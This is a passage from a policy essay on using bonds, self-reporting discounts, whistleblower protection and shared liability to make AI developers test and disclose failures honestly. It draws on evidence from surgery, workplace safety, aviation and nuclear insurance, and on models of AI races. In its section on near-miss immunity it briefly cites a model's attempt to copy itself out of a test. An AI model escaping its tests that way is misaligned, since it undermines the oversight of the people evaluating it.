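The evidence from medicine is stronger because researchers can follow the patients whom surgeons avoid as well as those they treat. In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after heart bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. These reports put the reputations of hospitals and surgeons at stake. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but only using recorded data, and doctors know things about their patients that aren't recorded. A surgeon could therefore improve a published rate by turning away patients who were sicker than their records showed.

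*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) tested whether this happened by comparing changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states. The study used records from 1987 to 1994 on nearly a million elderly Americans who had bypass surgery and almost 1.8 million who had heart attacks. Including the heart attack patients made the study convincing because surgeons can choose whom to operate on, but heart attacks are emergencies, so hospitals have little control over who arrives with one.

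After publication began, bypass patients in the two states were about 4 to 5 per cent less ill before surgery, relative to bypass patients elsewhere, judging by their hospital care in the previous year. Heart attack patients showed no such change. Surgeons did more bypasses, but all of the increase was among healthier patients.

The sicker heart attack patients, those who had also been in hospital during the previous year, did worse. The share who were readmitted with heart failure rose by a little over 2 percentage points, and the share who had another heart attack rose by about half a point. Their death rate rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis and didn't clearly change in another.

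Meanwhile, deaths within a year among patients who had bypasses fell by about 1 percentage point, which Dranove and colleagues attribute to surgeons choosing healthier patients. Anyone who looked only at these patients would instead have concluded that publication was saving lives.

The data covered at most the first four years, and public reporting may do more good over a longer period as weak surgeons improve or quit. Some patients may already have benefited, because teaching hospitals began to treat more of the severely ill. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026), a narrative review of the later research, found modest improvements in some outcomes, but also avoidance of risky patients and less willingness to try new techniques. The review didn't formally grade the quality of the studies.

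For an AI developer, the equivalent of a very sick patient might be an outside tester who is unusually good at getting models to misbehave. A developer with a stake on its test results would prefer a tester who finds fewer problems. It might also keep its most worrying model for internal use, where no published test applies, and submit a less worrying one for testing.

Dranove and colleagues suggest judging hospitals on everyone who arrives with an illness, not just those who get an operation. An authority could similarly judge a developer on all its models and let outsiders choose the tests. Anthropic's new risk reports are a step towards this because they include internal models, but only those the company itself decides might add significant risk.

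### Workers who don't report injuries

In March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers and injured 180. The refinery paid its workers bonuses for low injury rates, and an independent panel later found that they had feared reprisals for reporting dangerous conditions. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) uses this case to introduce the worry that such bonuses encourage people to hide injuries. It estimates that 22 per cent of American manufacturers had such schemes in 2010.

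There is little evidence for that worry. GAO found only two studies that tested whether safety rewards changed reporting, and neither found an effect. Only one looked at rewards for low injury counts, and it relied on nurses' impressions of how often their colleagues reported injuries. Several experts GAO interviewed still thought such rewards could discourage reporting, especially when the injury was easy to hide or a whole team would lose its bonus. This is hard to check because researchers rarely have the workers' medical records they would need to count unreported injuries.

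Punishment looks more harmful to reporting than lost bonuses. Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues (2013), in *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters*, surveyed 1,020 apprentices anonymously. Where employers disciplined injured workers or threatened to, 24 per cent of apprentices said that people reported injuries all or most of the time, compared with 48 per cent elsewhere. Reporting was slightly more common on sites that rewarded individuals or teams for having few injuries than on other sites. Only about 70 apprentices worked under the threat of discipline, and their employers may have been worse in other ways, so the survey can't show that discipline caused the lower reporting.

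If the difference is real, it counts against safety bonds, because a developer that forfeits money after admitting a failure is more like a carpenter who faces discipline than one who misses a bonus.

People have reasons besides fear for not reporting problems. Kyung, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, reviewed 20 American studies, in which between 20 and 91 per cent of workers didn't report injuries or illnesses to their managers or to compensation schemes. Workers also said that reporting took too much effort, or that the injury was minor or just part of the job. Engineers who see a model behave oddly may not report it for similar reasons, even at a company with nothing at stake.

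### A lower price for owning up

The most direct remedy for concealment is to penalize a developer less if it reports its own failure. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) identifies two advantages of this approach. The authority saves money because it doesn't have to detect people who come forward, and those people face a known penalty instead of an uncertain one. With AI, a bigger advantage may be that customers and other developers learn of a danger in time to protect themselves.

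In principle, the discount needn't weaken deterrence. If hiding a failure costs $200 million on average, a developer that can report it for $199 million has almost exactly as much reason to prevent the failure as before. The difficulty is that failures differ in how easily outsiders discover them. Here is what happens if an authority with a $1 billion bond charges $150 million for every reported failure:

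| Chance that outsiders discover a hidden failure | Expected loss from hiding it | What the developer does | Change in its expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50 million | Hides it | None |
| 20% | $200 million | Reports it | $50 million less |
| 90% | $900 million | Reports it | $750 million less |

The discount for self-reporting has no effect on the best-hidden failures, and it removes most of the deterrence for the obvious ones. An authority could charge more for failures it would probably have discovered anyway, but it would then have to estimate how often it misses each kind, which is difficult because it never sees the ones it misses.

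A developer could also keep quiet about a failure for months and report it only when a journalist starts asking questions. The authority can prevent this by limiting the discount to failures reported within, say, three days of the company learning of them. But that deadline doesn't affect a company that never learns of the failure. Heavier penalties for concealment have the same drawback, because the authority has to prove that the company knew, which gives managers a reason not to ask and staff a reason not to write things down. It would help to count the three days from when a reasonably careful company would have known, though lawyers could argue for years about when that was.

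### Immunity for near misses

The US aviation regulator, the FAA, goes further and waives the penalty for some mistakes. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a flying rule can report it within ten days to the space agency NASA. NASA has run this reporting system since 1976 because pilots were reluctant to confess to the FAA, which could ground them. It removes names before it shares the reports. The FAA may still record the violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence. The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, and a pilot with another violation in the previous five years can't use it.

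An AI version could cover near misses, such as a model's failed attempt to copy itself out of a test. Near misses show what might go wrong before anyone gets hurt. Kolt and colleagues would include them in the safety information that developers share with governments, independent experts and each other. They propose legal safe harbours for those who take part and penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. Kolt did this work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit from the safe harbours, but that doesn't affect whether the argument for them is sound.

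Anonymity would work less well for frontier developers than it does for pilots, because there are only a few such developers and America has hundreds of thousands of pilots. Kolt and colleagues accept that readers might guess which developer a report describes, and they would give governments the names anyway.

Immunity also reduces deterrence. Weil's plan for punitive damages relies on developers paying heavily for small incidents that reveal a much larger risk. An authority that forgives those incidents learns more about them but can't punish anyone for them. A reasonable compromise would be to forgive a near miss that hurt nobody if the developer fixes the cause, and to penalize a second one with the same cause. Developers would then argue about whether two incidents had the same cause.

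Somebody also has to check that disclosed problems are fixed. The FAA has a separate programme that spares airlines a fine if they disclose a violation, stop it and fix it. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed compulsory inspections for cracks on 46 planes, then kept flying them for several days. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure anyway. After two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, Southwest agreed in 2009 to pay $7.5 million.

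### Protecting staff who speak up

Whistleblower protection is supposed to encourage what those inspectors did. If protected staff raised the chance of discovery from 20 to 50 per cent, hiding a failure that forfeits $1 billion would cost a developer $500 million on average. The authority could then charge almost $500 million for a reported failure, instead of almost $200 million, and still give developers a reason to report, so the discount for reporting would weaken deterrence much less.

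Staff can also reveal that a manager cancelled a test or cut it short, which no incident report contains. The law would have to protect these disclosures explicitly, because protection that covers only reports of danger or illegal conduct might not help an engineer who knows that the company chose not to find out whether its system was safe.

A company with money at stake can limit who sees its test results. If 40 employees normally see the results of a biology test, and any of them could cost the company $1 billion by disclosing a failure, managers may restrict the results to five. The other 35 might have noticed a mistake in the test or known how to fix a flaw in the model. The company may also have good reasons for secrecy, since details of a model's dangerous abilities could help criminals. Letting staff take concerns to a regulator with secure systems would reduce the risk of leaks,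 but managers could still keep results from their colleagues.

### Staking the test instead of the result

A developer has a reason to run a test if it would lose its stake for skipping it, whatever the result might have been. In the earlier example, skipping the test saved $65 million. If an auditor could prove a skipped test half the time, a $130 million stake on running the test would cancel out the saving. If the developer could also report a flaw without forfeiting anything, $90 million would be enough.

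A little evidence from workplaces supports this approach. One study in GAO's review found fewer injuries where employers rewarded safe behaviour, such as pointing out hazards, but no difference where they rewarded low injury counts. GAO cautions that all the studies of safety rewards it reviewed had weaknesses that make their findings hard to generalize.

A dangerous test result will still cost the developer money, however generous the terms of the bond. If it causes a 60-day delay to a model that would earn $10 billion a year, the developer loses about $1.6 billion in revenue. A 10 per cent chance of such a delay adds $160 million to the expected cost of testing, so the stake on running the test has to rise from $90 million to $410 million. An authority can't waive the delay, because holding back a dangerous model is the reason for testing it.

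The usual objection to tying stakes to procedures is that it encourages box-ticking. Karnofsky similarly warns that people who have to implement a safeguard that seems unreasonable to them may try hard to meet its letter instead of its spirit. A developer could run every required test with as few attempts as the rules allow and neglect dangers the tests don't cover, much as accounting clawbacks led managers to swap one kind of manipulation for another.

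More detailed rules would stop some of this. The authority could require 300 attempts instead of 10, or make the developer give testers a version of the model without its usual refusals. But detailed rules go out of date quickly, and a developer that followed them all would keep its stake even if its model caused a disaster. So the developer should also have something to lose if harm occurs.

Kolt and colleagues suggest a looser arrangement, in which developers pay money in advance and get it back gradually for taking part in a reporting system in good faith. A good-faith requirement is harder to evade than a list of tests but also harder to judge, and a developer might reasonably fear losing money because an official disliked its attitude.

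An authority could instead keep a short list of compulsory tests and send an outside team to run a few others, without telling the developer in advance which ones. The developer would forfeit money for obstructing the team or for missing a compulsory test, but not for a bad result. The developer couldn't prepare for particular questions or stop after 10 attempts, and it would gain less by not looking for flaws, since someone else might find them anyway. The team would need deep access to the model and the skill to use it, and few people outside the leading developers have both.

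## How do stakes change competition between AI developers?

A stake can make a developer more careful but cause it to lose the market to a careless rival. Suppose developers A and B are competing for a market that will bring the winner $10 billion in profit. If they take equal care, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If only one hurries, by skipping tests it promised to run, its chance rises to 80 per cent. Hurrying also makes an accident more likely, and an accident would turn customers and lawmakers against both companies. Each developer that hurries therefore costs both of them $1 billion on average.

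Without stakes, each developer makes $2 billion more by hurrying than by being careful, whatever the other does. So both hurry and expect $3 billion each, although they could have had $5 billion each if both had been careful.

Now suppose a developer with a stake forfeits $5 billion if an auditor proves it skipped the tests, which the auditor can do half the time. Hurrying then costs that developer another $2.5 billion on average. The table gives expected profits in billions of dollars, with A's first. The figures in bold are the outcome when each developer makes its most profitable choice.

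| What they do | No stakes | Only A has a stake | Both have stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | **5, 5** |
| A is careful, B hurries | 1, 7 | **1, 7** | 1, 4.5 |
| A hurries, B is careful | 7, 1 | 4.5, 1 | 4.5, 1 |
| Both hurry | **3, 3** | 0.5, 3 | 0.5, 0.5 |

If only A has a stake, A is careful and B still hurries. An accident becomes less likely, but B will probably win the market. A is also $2 billion worse off than it would be without a stake, so it wouldn't volunteer for one.

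If both developers have stakes, both are careful and each gains $2 billion. Locking up $5 billion would cost each developer $250 million a year at the 5-point rate used earlier, so each would still gain overall if the race lasted less than eight years.

The size of the prize can undo all this. A bigger prize makes an 80 per cent chance of winning more valuable, while the stake stays the same:

| Prize | Gain from hurrying | Stake needed if auditors prove half of breaches |
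|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| $20 billion | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| $100 billion | $29 billion | $58 billion |
| $1 trillion | $299 billion | $598 billion |

The $5 billion stakes stop working once the prize exceeds about $11.7 billion. No developer could deposit $598 billion. An authority might do better to take away the lead itself by delaying the rushed model until the rival has finished its tests, because that penalty grows with the prize.

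### Promises that bind only if everyone signs

Game theorists have built more detailed models of such races. These models show what follows from their assumptions, not what AI developers have done.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models pairs of developers working over many rounds towards a large prize. Safe work costs more. Unsafe work is s times as fast, but a developer that does it has some chance of losing everything it has gained. Over time, developers copy the strategies that have earned the most.

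There are three possible situations, which depend on that chance of loss. The boundaries between them are 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), or 33 and 78 per cent if unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast:

- Below 33 per cent, developers hurry, and do better on average than if they had all been safe.
- Between 33 and 78 per cent, developers hurry, although they would all do better by being safe.
- Above 78 per cent, safe work wins out.

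Punishing all unsafe work can help in the middle range, but it also discourages risks worth taking in the lowest range. Han and colleagues therefore add a voluntary pledge, which takes effect only if both developers sign. If a signatory breaks the pledge, its rival or an outside institution slows it down, while a developer that doesn't sign can hurry without being punished. The pledge made unsafe work rarer in the middle range without suppressing it in the lowest.

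The pledge works largely because the most successful signatories slow down only if their rival has also signed. A developer therefore can't profit by refusing to sign while everyone else slows down. But when punishing a signatory that cheats slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers sign and cheat anyway.

In the model, a careless developer that causes a disaster loses its own winnings but harms nobody else, so a 20 per cent chance of disaster counts as worth taking. This is an important limit when applying the model to AI, because that risk might be reasonable for a product that could fail commercially but not for one that could help start a pandemic.

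### Sharing the prize

Another way to ease competition between developers is to make winning less valuable. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies a promise by developers to donate a share of any extraordinarily large profits to good causes. The promise isn't a stake, because a careful winner donates as much as a careless one.

In their model, each developer chooses a level of safety, which is its chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave every developer with nothing. More safety means slower progress. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability over the next developer. Let e be how bad a rival's victory seems compared with a disaster, from 0 (no worse than winning) to 1 (as bad as the disaster). If everyone knows who is ahead, the leader chooses a safety level of

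Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

With an advantage of 0.2 and an e of 0.5, the leader has a 40 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. If the developers promise to donate half the prize, and regard a donation as 20 per cent as bad as a disaster, losing matters less. This has the same effect as lowering e to about 0.28, and raises the leader's chance of avoiding disaster to 72 per cent. The leader is better off despite the donation because it is much more likely to have a prize to share.

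Bova and colleagues find that developers often gain from signing a windfall clause, and gain more when the race is more dangerous. In a typical case with two developers, even a promise to donate the whole windfall makes both better off if they consider the donation at most about 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so that no developer is bound by it alone.

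Those results depend on how much the developers value the good causes. In the example of A and B, donating $7 billion of the $10 billion prize would make hurrying unprofitable. But a careful developer would then expect to keep only $1.5 billion, half of what it expects when both hurry, so a developer that cared only about its own money wouldn't sign. The model also assumes that the winner keeps its promise, but a company with an enormous windfall might be powerful enough to resist the courts.

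### Newer models and an experiment

Recent models differ on whether developers would slow down without any stakes if a disaster would ruin them all. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the winner takes nearly everything, and racing remains rational even when the danger is existential. Each developer would suffer the catastrophe whether it led or followed, so the harm doesn't affect its choice between the two.

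*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) is more hopeful, perhaps because neither of its two firms wins the whole market. In its model, safety research advances at a fixed speed, and a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of that research. If the risk of disaster is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing can't last, because slowing down is more profitable. In between, the firms may race or slow down, depending on what they expect of each other. A stake might matter most in that middle range, where it could persuade each firm that the other will hold back. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, so inspections could help even if no firm forfeits its stake.

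*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares rules for one developer with rules for all. In the analysis, three developers take 18 months to race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common limit on the share of computing power they spend on making models more capable would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 4 per cent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario, so these figures are not forecasts. The comparison between the rules is more useful. If one developer adopts the limit alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

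Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits, but has no penalties and no limit on speed. The audits might lead to more safety work, but in the model each developer still gains as much from speeding up as before.

There is also a little evidence about how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an experiment in which paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of one, but increased the risk of a setback if that player won or tied. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent did not clearly change how often participants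 chose the unsafe option. They chose it more often after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more often when they were behind.

The findings about opponents and falling behind came from exploratory analyses of 338 people who were not running AI companies. Still, if executives behave similarly, seeing that a rival has a stake and is being careful may influence them more than an increase in their own stake.

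### Making rivals pay for one another's disasters

Under Friedman's proposal, if a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest, in shares that depend on how risky each one is. He took the idea from American insurance, where surviving insurers help pay the claims of one that fails.

Suppose a developer worth $200 billion causes $300 billion of damage. It pays everything it has, and four rivals pay the remaining $100 billion between them. If a formula assigns them 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the risk, the riskiest pays $40 billion and the safest $10 billion.

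The formula might use computing power, model size and AI revenue. These are easy to measure, but they mostly reflect how big a developer is. A developer that doubled its safety spending would still owe the same share unless the formula also counted audit results.

Friedman would normally make the responsible company exhaust its own money first, so that it can't shift the cost to its rivals. But he sees reasons to keep some companies in business. A company that went bankrupt might be close to a safety breakthrough, or its staff and technology might end up with someone less careful. In such cases, the rivals could step in earlier and lend it the money.

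American nuclear power already has a shared pool for accident costs. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, owners buy $500 million of private liability insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every owner must contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors. With 95 reactors in the scheme, that adds about $15 billion. Owners don't pay into this second layer in advance. The Congressional Research Service (2025) explains that the assessments fall equally on all large reactors, so owners pay the same amount per reactor however well they run their plants.

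Even the worst accident at an American nuclear power plant, at Three Mile Island in 1979, didn't require a pool that size. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, roughly half the private insurance then available.

An AI pool would have far fewer contributors than the nuclear pool. In March 2026, a White House official counted "at least five" frontier developers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). If one of five failed, the other four would have to pay $3.75 billion each to match the nuclear pool, or $31 billion each to cover another Hurricane Katrina. Damage on the scale of the coronavirus pandemic would require $4 trillion each, more than twice what Anthropic was worth when it listed its shares.

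### Would rivals watch each other?

Shared liability is attractive mainly because developers understand each other's technology better than any regulator does. Friedman predicts that they would monitor each other and share safety tools to protect their own money. The first difficulty with this prediction is free-riding.

The four rivals might have to pay $100 billion between them. Suppose that monitoring the fifth developer would cost $50 million a year and make the catastrophe 0.1 percentage points less likely. Monitoring would save the four rivals an average of $100 million a year, so it would be worthwhile for them as a group. But even the rival with the largest share would save only $40 million, so none of them would pay for it alone. They would have to split the cost, perhaps through a mutual insurer like the one Dattani proposes.

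A developer can also profit from a rival's failure. If the rival's collapse would bring it $50 billion in new customers and a $20 billion bill, it has little financial reason to prevent the collapse. To investigate the rival, it would also need access to the rival's most valuable secrets.

Nuclear operators review each other's plants through an institute they set up after Three Mile Island. Shared liability probably explains little of this. If the reviews made a very costly accident 0.1 percentage points less likely each year, they would save an owner at most $158,000 a year per reactor in contributions. Owners had better reasons, such as the fear that another accident would lead to stricter rules or turn the public against nuclear power. AI developers may already have similar reasons to watch each other.

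The pool could also fail to pay victims when they need it. An AI disaster might lead governments to suspend every company's models, and investors might sell shares in all of them. Each rival would then get a bill for $31 billion just as it lost its revenue and its ability to borrow. Requiring developers to deposit part of their contribution in advance would protect some of the money, but they couldn't use that part for anything else.

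### Safety agreements or cartels?

Developers could also try to escape the race by agreeing that each will post a bond if the others do. That might be illegal in America. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that when competitors agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without considering the reasons for it. Commitments, checks and penalties would make a joint pause more effective, but they would also be evidence of an unlawful agreement. A safety argument might not help, because the Supreme Court rejected one from a society of engineers, which had claimed that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

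Even talk of slowing down can lead to litigation. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a September 2026 case accusing the four companies of coordinating a slowdown. AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

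Suspicion of bonds between AI developers is reasonable, because a bond can enforce a harmful promise as well as a good one. If developers had to forfeit $5 billion for releasing a model before an agreed date, the bond might give them time for testing or protect them from competition.

A law requiring the bonds would avoid most of this. Felstead points out that obeying a legal duty to stop plainly isn't a conspiracy, and the same should apply to a legal duty to post a bond. Friedman suggests that the law creating shared liability should explicitly exempt safety agreements.

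Congress is also considering a narrower exemption. A bill introduced in July 2026 would protect developers who jointly delay a model to reduce certain serious dangers, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, whose authors' organisation advised the bill's sponsors. The developers would have to notify the Justice Department first and, if sued, prove that they had acted in good faith and solely to reduce those dangers.

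### Who could afford a bond?

A bond of the same size for everyone would hardly affect the largest developers and would exclude the smallest. A bond that depends on a company's value has the opposite fault:

| Developer's value | $1 billion bond, as a share of its value | Bond set at 1 per cent of its value |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 0.1% | $10 billion |
| $20 billion | 5% | $200 million |
| $500 million | 200% | $5 million |

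The $500 million company could look for a surety, but at the 15 per cent a year that some risky Texas oil firms paid, a $1 billion guarantee would cost it $150 million a year. It would probably leave the business, as many of the smallest Texas producers did when they had to post bonds. The company could afford the $5 million bond, but that would cover very little of the victims' losses if its model caused a disaster.

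SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act leave a similar gap by exempting companies below a revenue threshold from their strictest duties. LawAI warned California that better algorithms, distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and giving models more computing power when they answer may make models below a threshold worth regulating. A legislature could require a bond from a company of any size whose model shows a dangerous ability in testing, but somebody would have to test small companies' models too.

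The bond could be fairly small if it is meant to make a developer keep a promise. A start-up that saves $2 million by skipping a test would need to post only $4 million if auditors prove half of such breaches. The bond would have to be larger if releasing sooner could win the start-up a large market. Even then, it wouldn't compensate anyone for a catastrophe.

Excluding companies that can't pay for the disasters they risk may be the right result, as Shavell's work on minimum assets suggests. Having fewer competitors might also make the race less dangerous. In the cases Gan calculates, adding developers raises the total risk, even when each puts a smaller share of its computing power into capabilities.

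But exclusion also protects the companies that remain. Customers would have fewer developers to switch to after a scandal, and a government would find it harder to suspend one of two suppliers than one of ten. Han and colleagues note the worry that heavy regulation helps a few big companies dominate. A post defending Anthropic, reproduced in The Code/X Archive, responds that the company tries to propose rules that slow frontier developers and help smaller ones, and cites the exemption in SB 53.

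The effect on the largest developers is a good test of which argument applies. A $1 billion bond that costs a trillion-dollar company $50 million a year and removes its challengers is mainly a barrier to entry. The case for excluding those challengers would be much stronger if the rule also required a stake large enough to change how the trillion-dollar company behaves.

### Models that anyone can download

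Because a developer can't recall weights it has published, an authority would struggle to decide when to return the developer's bond. Suppose the authority kept $1 billion for five years, the period for which the Future of Life Institute's model bill would hold developers liable after they publish weights. The bond would cost the developer $250 million. Since people could download the model for free, the developer would probably not publish the weights.

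That would be good if the model could help somebody make a biological weapon, but a loss if it were harmless. Amodei has called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). A bond rule should therefore depend on tests done before publication, with the model's refusals removed, because users can cheaply remove them.

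Openness could even slow the race. In Gan's model, developers that immediately publish everything they learn about improving their AI systems slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule, because nobody can get ahead. Gan adds that real releases come late, leave things out and help foreign rivals.

### Developers in other countries

The United States can't easily require a bond from a company with no business in America. In July 2026, Axios reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model with open weights, came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Congress could require a bond from foreign companies that sell to Americans, but a company that gives its weights away doesn't need American customers. Congress could also require a bond from American cloud companies that offer such a model. This bond would cover use by businesses that rent the model, but not by criminals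 who run their own copy.

Foreign competition also limits how long a stake can delay American developers before they lose their lead. According to Just Security, Chris Meserole, who runs an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, has testified that foreign developers are four to six months behind. A bond that adds two months of testing should leave American companies ahead, but one that enforces a year's pause might not. Anthropic wants stricter controls on chip exports and on distillation, which would slow Chinese developers, giving American ones more time. Both measures would also help Anthropic commercially.

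Courts also have trouble with harm that crosses borders. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a company in South-East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, local courts probably have jurisdiction over the company that runs it, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. A bond held in the patient's country would put at least some money within the court's reach, though few small countries could persuade a foreign developer to post one.

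Governments could agree to require similar stakes from their own developers and to compensate each other's victims. In the model from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), whether two countries race or accept a moratorium depends on how much the winner gains, as it does for companies. The United States belongs to a treaty that pools money for nuclear accidents, but the treaty currently adds at most about $57 million to the compensation available for an accident on American soil.
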